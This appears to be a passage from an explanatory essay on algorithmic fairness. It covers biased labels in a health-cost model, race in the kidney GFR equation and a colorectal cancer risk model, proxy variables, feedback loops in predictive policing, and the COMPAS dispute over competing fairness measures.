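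This is good evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because almost nothing else changed. However, the measure of success, the number of recorded conditions, may also understate illness in people who see doctors less often. In the original sample, Black patients made 4.3 outpatient visits a year, while White patients, who were healthier, made 4.9.

### What kind of decision it was

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, studied how companies turn a vague goal into something a model can predict. One of the researchers spent six months working as a data scientist at a large American company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. A manager asked the data scientists to improve the "quality" of these leads, and the staff disagreed about what quality meant.

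The team first agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared records of whom they had financed, so the team turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for about a tenth of its leads. The business staff believed that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team used "above 500" as the label. The label stood for a dealer's decision, which stood for the quality of the lead. Many of the scores came only as ranges such as 476 to 525, and models did little better than chance at sorting people in that range. The company eventually halted the project.

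The two labels would have had different effects on borrowers. With dealers' decisions as the label, the model would have sent each dealer the sort of customer it had financed before, repeating any prejudice in those past choices. With credit scores as the label, dealers might have seen people they would previously have overlooked, but the model would have sent them nobody with a score below 500. Passi and Barocas don't think either label is obviously fairer. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of either, and that the choice depended much more on the available data, the price of more data and the needs of the business.

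Health costs, like credit scores, are convenient to use. Insurers already record them, whereas health has many aspects and no single agreed measure. Obermeyer and colleagues, citing Passi and Barocas, call the choice of label "perhaps the single most important decision" in developing a prediction algorithm. They did not observe how the manufacturer chose its label, so the comparison with CarCorp is only suggestive. But the comparison offers a plausible account of how a company could decide who deserves help while its staff were trying to solve a data problem. *Measurement as Bricolage (2025)* likewise describes data scientists who have to repurpose existing data because they can't collect data to suit their goals.

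As with the bank's held-back loans, ordinary testing would not have revealed the bias, because the test labels were also costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found it only because they had a separate measure of health.

### The case for cost

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. Care programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs may offer the largest savings. Costs are also well measured and closely correlated with illness. The manufacturer followed general practice. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used models by how accurately they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar models.

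The argument from savings supports a different label, though. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care programmes save money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that wanted only to save money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs. In the experiment, using that label raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

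Cost is a more natural label when the purpose is financial. *From Data to Wisdom (2026)* notes that actuaries can use predicted spending to set prices and reserves, but that it may be the wrong criterion for deciding who would benefit from care. The choice has consequences even for payments. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, adjusts its payments to private health plans according to their members' expected costs. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes a model that predicts cost much better than the existing formula. It puts 15.8% of Black and 22.9% of Hispanic members in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the existing formula. The new figures are close to what Medicare actually spent. If Medicare used this model, plans would probably receive less for many of these members,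 and payments would follow past spending more closely.

*Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* instead fits the payment formula to "fair spending targets" for minority groups. This makes the value judgement explicit, since someone has to decide how much spending is fair.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label. That seems right if the check is whether cost is a good measure of how much care people use. Cost would have failed a check that compared it with illness separately for Black and White patients, which is essentially what Obermeyer and colleagues did.

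### Later work on choosing labels

Some researchers have since tried to detect a bad label before training a full model on it. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested the three labels from the 2019 experiment on 1,024 patient records, half from Black and half from White patients. For each label, they trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the records of high-risk patients, and estimated how many examples it needed to do this well for each race. With total cost as the label, the estimates for the two races differed by a factor of about 1.4, which suggests that the label selected different kinds of patient from each group. With chronic conditions as the label, there was no statistically significant difference. The method takes little computation, but it tests only whether the patients selected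 from each group resemble each other, so a label could pass and still be a poor measure of need in both groups.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential originals. They trained two models that differed only in their label, which was health costs for one and chronic conditions for the other, then converted both sets of predictions into numbers of chronic conditions. The cost model underestimated Black patients' illness relative to White patients', and changing the label to chronic conditions narrowed the gap by 0.47 conditions, leaving 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's. The original study had not examined this gap, which disappeared with the chronic-conditions label.

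They applied the same analysis to the commercial score and found that label bias between equally ill patients explained only part of Black patients' disadvantage. The score also underestimated illness in patients of both races who had high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. This group contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients', which explained another part of the disadvantage, although a racial gap remained within the group. These results describe synthetic records, which may differ from the real ones.

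A model that uses a medical label instead of cost can still miss people in need. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* examines the rules that American states use to identify medically frail adults in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. These rules miss most adults with functional disabilities, and they miss a larger share of Black, Native American and rural patients. The proposed remedies include counting a wider range of diagnoses and no longer requiring a doctor to certify frailty, which is an obstacle for patients who rarely see one.

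*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from care management. The study followed 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. Some clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while others began ranking them by how much care management was likely to reduce that risk. Ranking the same patients both ways produced two lists whose top thirds had only 20.4% of patients in common. The new ranking favoured people with recent diagnoses or insurance problems over those with many established illnesses.

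Patients at the clinics that changed had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months (one member-month is one patient enrolled for one month) than the 188 expected. That is a very large effect for a programme that engaged fewer than a third of the patients. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the researchers worked for the company that ran the programme and developed the ranking. The result needs to be tested in a randomised trial. Even if a trial confirms it, predicted benefit isn't necessarily the right label, because the people running a health system may think they owe help to the sickest patients first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* accepts that there can be strong moral reasons for putting those patients first.

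Researchers still use health costs to evaluate models. *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients (2026)* evaluates a new model partly by the share of total spending its highest-ranked patients account for. The top quarter accounted for 39.3% of spending, compared with 22.7% for the top quarter ranked by body mass index.

Analysts have also begun to let AI systems make such choices. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models to write code for predicting patients' costs from the same synthetic records. Patients already in a care programme may cost less because it is helping them, so a model trained on everyone's recorded costs could mistake people who need the programme for people who don't. A correct solution would predict what each patient would cost without the programme. When the prompt gave no hint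 of the programme's effect on costs, none of the 180 responses from the six older models did this, and only 3 of 150 from the five newer ones did. When the prompt plainly described the effect, the newer models' solutions were correct 99% of the time.

The task used cost as the outcome, so it did not test whether a language model would object to cost as a measure of need. Zhang and Coston also cite an experiment by Anthropic in which AI agents had randomly assigned instructions to favour one outcome measure over another. In that experiment, 92% of expert analysts chose the measure their agent favoured.

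## Choosing the inputs: race in medical formulas

After choosing a label, a developer must decide which facts about a person the model may use. Race is a hard input to decide on. The health-cost model disadvantaged Black patients even though it had no race input, while many older medical formulas use race openly. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from such formulas. Some of these formulas are short enough to read in full, so a reader can see how race affected their results and what changed when it was removed.

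### The kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. To measure it, a doctor must give the patient a tracer and follow how fast the body clears it, which is impractical for routine care. Laboratories instead use formulas that estimate GFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The less the kidneys filter, the more creatinine stays in the blood. But people also differ in how much creatinine they make, so the formulas include facts such as age and sex that help predict it.

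American laboratories long used the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, which takes its name from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it is:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black

The version for women has slightly different numbers, and the 2021 version has the same form without the last factor. The result is in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, and a GFR below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. Suppose a 55-year-old man has a creatinine of 3.6, which is four times 0.9.

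| | 2009, if Black | 2009, if not Black | 2021, any race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 141 | 141 | 142 |
| Creatinine factor | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.189 |
| Age factor | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.710 |
| Race factor | 1.159 | 1 | none |
| Estimated GFR | 20.7 | 17.8 | 19.1 |

The difference matters because Americans who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, a White man with these results already qualified and a Black man did not. At this age, a White man qualified once his creatinine reached 3.27, and a Black man only once it reached 3.70. Under the 2021 equation, both qualify at 3.47.

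### Where the 1.159 came from

This number came from a regression. The collaboration pooled ten studies that had used a tracer to measure the GFR of 8,254 people in total, and looked for the factors that best reproduced those measurements. Black participants had a measured GFR about 16% higher than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the regression produced a factor of 1.159. The collaboration also tried weight, diabetes and past organ transplants as inputs, but left them out because they barely improved the estimates.

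The usual explanation was that Black Americans have more muscle on average and therefore make more creatinine. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* calls this a "biological conjecture", and HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls it a misconception and a stereotype. The equation has no input for muscle, so a frail Black man and a Black weightlifter of the same age and creatinine level get the same 16% adjustment.

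The Black and non-Black participants also differed in ways not obviously connected to muscle. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) reports that 37% of the non-Black participants had diabetes, compared with 11% of the Black participants. Healthy people offering to donate a kidney made up 17% of the non-Black group and 3% of the Black group. The regression did not account for which study each person came from, so part of the 16% could reflect how the studies recruited people.

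It is also unclear how far the factor applies outside the United States. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared estimates of kidney function for Ghanaian and African Surinamese people in Europe with those for people of non-African descent. The two African-descent groups appeared to have kidney function 3 to 5 points better than the comparison group's with the race factor, but 9 to 10 points worse without it. The estimates alone can't show which result is correct.

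### Taking race out

Some hospitals removed race from the equation by deleting the 1.159 multiplier and giving everybody the non-Black estimate. Inker and colleagues instead refitted the whole equation without race, producing the 2021 version, which the main American kidney organisations recommended that year. They tested both approaches on 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black, by comparing the estimates with measured GFR.

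| Formula | Median error, Black participants | Median error, non-Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, with cystatin C added | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Critics of the 2009 equation were right that it made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. A factor of about 1.1 would have treated Black patients and other patients alike in these data. But the 2021 equation makes Black patients' kidneys look less healthy than they are, by almost as much, and introduces a new error for everyone else.

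Refitting could not have closed the gap between the groups, which is 7.6 points with either race-free creatinine equation. A formula without race must give the same estimate to any two people with the same creatinine, age and sex, even if their groups differ on average. Refitting only changes how the error is divided between the groups. When Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100%, each group's error changed but the gap did not. The share of Black participants in the old studies therefore determined how the error is now divided, although nobody recruited with that in mind.

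A different measure of accuracy gives a more favourable result. The share of estimates within 30% of the measured value rose from 85.1% to 87.2% for Black participants and fell from 89.5% to 86.5% for other participants, leaving the two groups almost level. Whether removing race made the equation fairer therefore depends on which of these measures matters.

The change also altered who counts as having chronic kidney disease. Inker and colleagues estimated that the 2021 equation would raise the number of Black adults with the disease from 4.56 to 5.18 million and reduce the number of other adults with it from 25.17 to 22.02 million. Deleting the race factor has a larger effect on Black adults than switching to the 2021 equation. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that deleting it would put another 981,038 of them below 60.

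### Waiting time given back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, prohibited race-based GFR estimates in July 2022. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes the correction that followed for people already waiting. From January 2023, hospitals had to search their lists for Black candidates whom the old estimates had delayed and apply to backdate their waiting time. Each application needed evidence of an old estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the adjustment for race (Organ Donation Alliance, 2023). The 55-year-old man with estimates of 20.7 and 19.1 would have qualified. Good Morning America reported on a woman whose waiting time was backdated from 2019 to 2015.

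The latest follow-up, a 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues, covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 56,344 of them Black. According to BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates*, 21,119 Black candidates had been credited with extra waiting time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of about 51,000 years. HCPLive reports a resulting increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates. The study compared trends before and after the policy, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but waiting time directly affects who is offered a kidney.

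The researchers also found no significant change in transplants from deceased donors among non-Black or Hispanic candidates (HCPLive, 2026). But kidneys are scarce, and a loss spread over 125,000 other people might be too small to detect. The gains have since levelled off. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund says this is because the policy was a one-time correction, and he thinks the remaining difficulty is getting people onto the waiting list.

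The correction itself depends on race, so the OPTN needs an accurate record of the input whose effects it is trying to undo. Poff explains that a candidate registered as White can't receive the correction. In 2025 the OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee therefore proposed that hospitals have a written procedure for confirming each new candidate's race. Commenters worried that hospitals might overlook candidates of mixed background.

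### The case against removal

The main objection to omitting race is that the same creatinine level indicates, on average, different kidney function in the two groups, and a formula without race ignores this difference. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, found that omitting race caused systematic misclassification, even when they accounted for many influences on creatinine other than kidney function. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review that compares this study with Inker's, describes the bias as modest in Inker's study and larger in Hsu's.

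Errors in either direction can harm patients. An estimate that is too low can bring earlier treatment, but it can also lead to a false diagnosis or stop a doctor from prescribing a useful drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. An estimate that is too high can hide disease and expose a patient to such a drug. A low estimate helps somebody hoping to join the transplant list. Laboratories report one number for all these purposes, so no formula suits every patient.

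There is also little direct evidence about accuracy near the transplant threshold. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants in Inker's test data had a measured GFR below 30. The median errors in the table mostly describe people with much healthier kidneys, so they may not hold at a GFR of 20.

According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, the federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without the separate value for Black people, because Black people make up a smaller share of the population in Europe. This version is more accurate for non-Black patients, but in Inker's data it had the largest error for Black patients.

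A better input would resolve much of the dispute. Cystatin C is a blood protein that, like creatinine, rises as filtration falls. Formulas based on it alone had errors below one point in both groups without using race, and Hsu and colleagues also found that it avoided the problem. Inker and colleagues recommend using it more often alongside creatinine, although laboratories would need faster and cheaper ways to measure it.

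### Family history and bowel cancer

In the kidney equation, race adjusted the estimate for everyone in a group by the same percentage. Race can also change how much weight a model gives to another input, which matters if that input is less reliable for some people. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines this for colorectal cancer. Having a parent or sibling with the disease raises a person's risk, but only people who know about their relative's cancer can report it.

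A long-running study in the southeastern United States included 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, 69% of them Black and the rest White. Most had joined through community health centres. Black participants were more likely than White participants to answer "don't know" about a relative's cancer (7.2% against 4.4%) and less likely to report colorectal cancer in the family (5.9% against 8.4%), although they developed the disease slightly more often. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found similar gaps in the records of 522,105 primary care patients, with the completeness of family history differing by race, sex and language.

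Zink and colleagues fitted two models of ten-year colorectal cancer risk. The race-blind model used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The second model added race and let the weight of family history differ between Black and White participants. The results are odds ratios, which for a rare disease roughly equal one group's risk divided by another's.

| Comparison | Race-blind model | Model with race |
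|---|---|---|
| White participants, family history reported against not | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black participants, family history reported against not | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Black against White participants, neither reporting a family history | not in model | 1.38 |

The race-blind model had to use a single weight, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black ones. Overall, it underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Adding race improved the calibration for both groups but hardly changed the model's ability to rank people by risk, which rose from 0.606 to 0.613 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It clearly changed who might be offered screening, though, raising Black participants' share of the riskier half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

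Zink and colleagues attribute the difference in weights largely to under-reporting. But unreported histories alone would have a much smaller effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Black participants have a family history that raises their risk 1.8 times, but only 59 report it. The other 41 would be counted with the 900 who have no such history, raising that group's average risk by less than 4%. Those who reported a history would still have about 1.74 times the risk of the rest, far above 1.02. To reach 1.02, many of the reported histories would also have to be wrong, or family history would have to matter less in this group for another reason. Zink and colleagues accept that other kinds of misreporting may contribute. Their result held when they treated "don't know" as a separate answer and when they controlled for education, income and insurance.

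The larger share of Black participants in the riskier half must come from the 1.38, because lowering the weight of family history can only reduce the predicted risk of Black participants who report one. Zink and colleagues think the 1.38 reflects several things, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. They don't recommend including race in every model. If a model has a biased label, for example, adding race may not improve its predictions.

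*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor et al., 2023) describes the wider disagreement over using race as a predictor. Some people fear that including it makes a social category look like a biological one, and that doctors will judge patients by their group's average. Others fear that leaving it out makes predictions worse for everybody and worst for minorities. The study's results justified the second fear. The first remains, because a more accurate prediction can still mislead a doctor about why a patient is at risk.

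### What remains after deletion

People sometimes delete a protected attribute so that the model will ignore it, which works only if the other inputs contain no information about it. Suppose a bank has 1,000 past borrowers, half from group A and half from group B. In every postcode, 10% of group A and 20% of group B defaulted. The bank deletes the group column and keeps the postcode.

| Postcode | Borrowers from A | Borrowers from B | Defaults | Predicted risk |
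|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 60 | 12% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 90 | 18% |

Living in the south has no effect on default in this example, but the model still learns to treat it as a risk because a borrower who lives there probably belongs to group B. The average prediction is 13.2% for group A and 16.8% for group B, so 3.6 points of the original 10-point gap remain. Borrowers from group A who live in the south now look riskier than they are. If the bank adds inputs such as first language and school, and together they identify a person's group 95% of the time, the average gap grows to 8.1 points.

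The same thing happened on a small scale in the kidney equation. The Black participants in the fitting data were older than the others (53 against 44 on average), had higher creatinine and were less often women. When Inker and colleagues refitted the equation without race, every remaining factor changed in the direction one would expect if these inputs were partly standing in for race. The new equation lowers the estimate less for each year of age, so part of the old adjustment for race has become an adjustment for age that applies to old people of every race. At a creatinine of 0.9, the new estimate is higher than the old non-Black estimate by 3.5% for a 30-year-old man and 7.3% for a 70-year-old man.

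Deleting a factor from a finished formula leaves the other numbers unchanged, so it doesn't cause this shift. But those numbers came from a fit that included race, so deleting race produced the 7.1-point error for Black participants.

### What race stood for

Doctors took the 1.159 in the kidney equation to reflect a biological difference in muscle. The 1.38 in the cancer model probably reflects mostly social exposure, such as missed screening and poor access to care. The different weights for family history at least partly reflect data quality. People added these interpretations after fitting the models. For race, the regressions used only a column that recorded whether each participant was Black.

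Nobody can tell from the coefficient alone what produced it. The regression could give 1.159 if Black participants made more creatinine because they had more muscle, if the difference came from diet, or if it came from how some studies recruited Black patients and measured their GFR. More participants of the same kind would make the number more precise without separating these explanations, a problem that statisticians have described formally. Additional measurements can help. Hsu and colleagues accounted for other influences on creatinine and found that the difference remained, which counts against a simple explanation based on muscle but doesn't establish another cause.

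The right remedy depends on what race stands for in the formula. If it stands for muscle, doctors could measure muscle, or use cystatin C so that they don't have to. If it stands for missed screening, the coefficient should shrink as screening improves, and a hospital that keeps using the old value will overestimate Black patients' risk. If it stands for poor records, clinics could check what patients report against their relatives' medical files. The two weights for family history should then move closer together. If they didn't, something other than the records would have to be the cause.

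## Choosing the data: arrest records as a measure of crime

The cancer records had gaps because some patients did not know their family history. Police records have gaps too, and what they contain depends partly on where the police look. A model trained on arrests can predict more crime in an area just because police are more active there. If officers follow its predictions, their new records may make the error look correct.

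### From an offence to an arrest

An offence leads to an arrest only if someone notices it, the police learn of it, and an officer finds a suspect and chooses an arrest over a warning. The number of arrests therefore depends on both the number of offences and the share that lead to an arrest. Suppose two groups each commit 1,000 drug offences a year, and the police make an arrest for 2% of the offences in the first group and 6% in the second. The records would show 20 arrests for the first group and 60 for the second, so using arrests to measure crime would make the second group appear to offend three times as often.

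In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023), Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues reverse the calculation by dividing arrests by the arrest rate, which here gives 1,000 offences for both groups. But arrest records don't contain the arrest rate, so researchers have to estimate it from other sources, such as surveys that ask people about offences they have committed or suffered.

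Patrols affect arrest records more for some offences than for others. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). A burglary usually has a victim who may call the police, but drug possession usually doesn't, so arrests for possession depend heavily on where officers go and whom they search.

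### Drug records in Oakland

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can send patrols there. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, published its algorithm, which resembles models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. The algorithm assigns each area a background crime rate, and each recorded incident raises the predicted rate there by an amount that fades with time. The company's founders described the system as race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

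In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran this algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They first compared the records with an estimate of how many people in each area used illegal drugs. They based the estimate on a national health survey and a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents with the same make-up as the real city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but the police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

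Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm forecast drug crime for every day of 2011. It mostly picked areas that the police records already over-represented. Lum and Isaac describe such a model as "predicting future policing, not future crime". If police had followed the forecasts, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm did not use race, but location could stand in for it, as the bank's postcodes did.

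The survey estimates are rough because they apply national patterns to local residents and count drug users where they live. They would miss a street market that attracted buyers from the whole city. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than sale. But police can also arrest buyers for possession near a market, so this only partly answers the objection.

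PredPol objected on different grounds, saying that it did not forecast drug crime. The company told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it left out drug offences because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That reason supports Lum and Isaac's claim about the records, but the exclusion means that their experiment doesn't describe what PredPol's customers were doing. The Markup (2021) also noted that the Oakland study did not use the company's actual predictions. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that The Markup's own investigation found predictions that were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. Without a separate measure of crime, nobody can tell how much of that difference was an error.

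### The feedback loop

In their Oakland forecasts, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would not change the records. In a second simulation, they added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the new records back into it. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. They chose the 20% themselves, but the result would go in the same direction as long as officers found more crime where they spent more time.

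Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but by chance the police start with 11 records from district A and 10 from district B. Each day, they forecast more crime in the district with more records and send a patrol there, which logs five incidents. The patrol always goes to district A, although it would also log five incidents a day in district B. After ten days, district A has 61 records and district B still has 10. If the police check each forecast against that day's new records, every forecast will appear correct.

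Now suppose that residents report incidents too, in equal numbers from each district.

| | District A | District B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| After ten days, patrol records only | 61 | 10 | 86% |
| With 5 residents' reports a day from each district | 111 | 60 | 65% |
| With 20 residents' reports a day from each district | 261 | 210 | 55% |
| With 5 reports a day from each and no patrol records | 61 | 60 | 50% |

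The reports bring the shares closer together because they come in from district B even when no patrol is there. But district A still has more records, so the patrol still goes there every day. The gap stays at one record only if the police don't add what the patrol finds to the data.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a less rigid patrol rule. They represented each record as a ball in an urn, red for district A and black for district B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. A district with 60% of the balls therefore has a 60% chance of a visit. The aim is for each district's share of visits to match its share of crime.

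If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting records and on luck in the early draws, so the system does not reliably reach an equal split. The result is worse if the rates differ slightly. Suppose a visit to district A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to district B has an 11% chance. District B should then get about 52% of the visits, but in the long run it gets practically all of them. When 80% of the balls are black, the next new ball has an 81.5% chance of being black, because the officer is usually in district B and finds crime there slightly more often. This chance is always a little higher than the current share of black balls, so the share keeps growing.

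Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's figures for the two Oakland areas with the most drug records. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of the police to the first area, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Adding residents' reports prevents this. If the reports are accurate and count as much as the officers' own finds, the formula they derive gives the first area about 60% of the police, a fairly small error. However, their simulations of PredPol's algorithm still showed signs of runaway feedback when the data included many residents' reports.

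Their remedy is to discard some of the patrol records. If officers spend 90% of their days in district A and 10% in district B, and crime is equal, they will find nine times as much crime in district A. Discarding 90% of the records from district A and 10% of those from district B leaves equal numbers. In simulations with this filter, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the right split. The filter works only if officers sometimes visit both districts, so it couldn't help in the example where the patrol never goes to district B. It also assumes that officers and residents record crime in proportion to how much there is, which Ensign and colleagues admit is doubtful.

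People in some places report crime less often than people in others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that simulated forecasts for Bogotá using only victims' reports. The forecasts had too few hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to report, whatever the actual crime rate. Using victims' reports instead of arrest records can weaken the feedback loop but introduce a different error.

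The same study simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, an older practice that uses simple statistics to send officers where past crime was high. Both produced feedback, so the problem is not limited to newer software. The predictive method was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. In some cases, both methods sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, because the direction of the feedback depends on the records a city starts with.

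In a field trial in Los Angeles, an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two kinds of day. This is some evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after the algorithm had been used for a long time.

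### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

Courts use similar records to judge individuals. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. It treated scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

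| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| New arrests among those with higher-risk scores | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people with a new arrest, COMPAS had given low scores to 48% of White defendants and 28% of Black defendants.

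Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both groups, since 63% and 59% of the people with such scores were arrested again. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a processing error that had raised the overall rate of new arrests in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so it did not settle the dispute.

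Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both sides could be right. As with the bank's borrowers, the groups' recorded rates differed: 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were arrested again. A hypothetical tool scores two groups of 1,000 people with these rates. In each group, it gives a higher-risk score to 60% of the people who will be arrested again, and 60% of its higher-risk scores are correct, so it works equally well for both groups by these two measures.

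| | Group with a 51% rate | Group with a 39% rate |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 510 | 390 |
| New arrest and higher-risk score | 306 | 234 |
| All higher-risk scores | 510 | 390 |
| Higher-risk score but no new arrest | 204 | 156 |
| No new arrest | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 42% | 26% |

The general formula is:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group with a new arrest, v is the share of higher-risk scores that are correct, and m is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool scored as low risk. If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates have to differ.

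Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of White defendants, while keeping v equal, would mean giving low scores to about 70% of the Black defendants who are later arrested again. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let v differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores in general. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, the groups should have equal average scores among people who have the outcome, and they should also have equal average scores among people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rate of the outcome. The proof also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.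 Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more, as officials later did for a welfare fraud model in Amsterdam.

### What both sides counted as reoffending

ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Northpointe's own validation study had also used arrests, and Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism as "future arrest". A "false positive" in this dispute is therefore someone with a higher-risk score whom the police did not arrest again, including anyone who reoffended without getting caught.

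Chouldechova acknowledged the problem at the end of her paper. Courts care about reoffending, which nobody observes directly, and she cited FBI figures showing that the police had solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch people in one group more often, a test of fairness based on arrests can mislead. Rearrest rates of 51% and 39% could arise even if 60% of both groups reoffended and the police caught 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. Nobody could rule this out from the arrest records alone.

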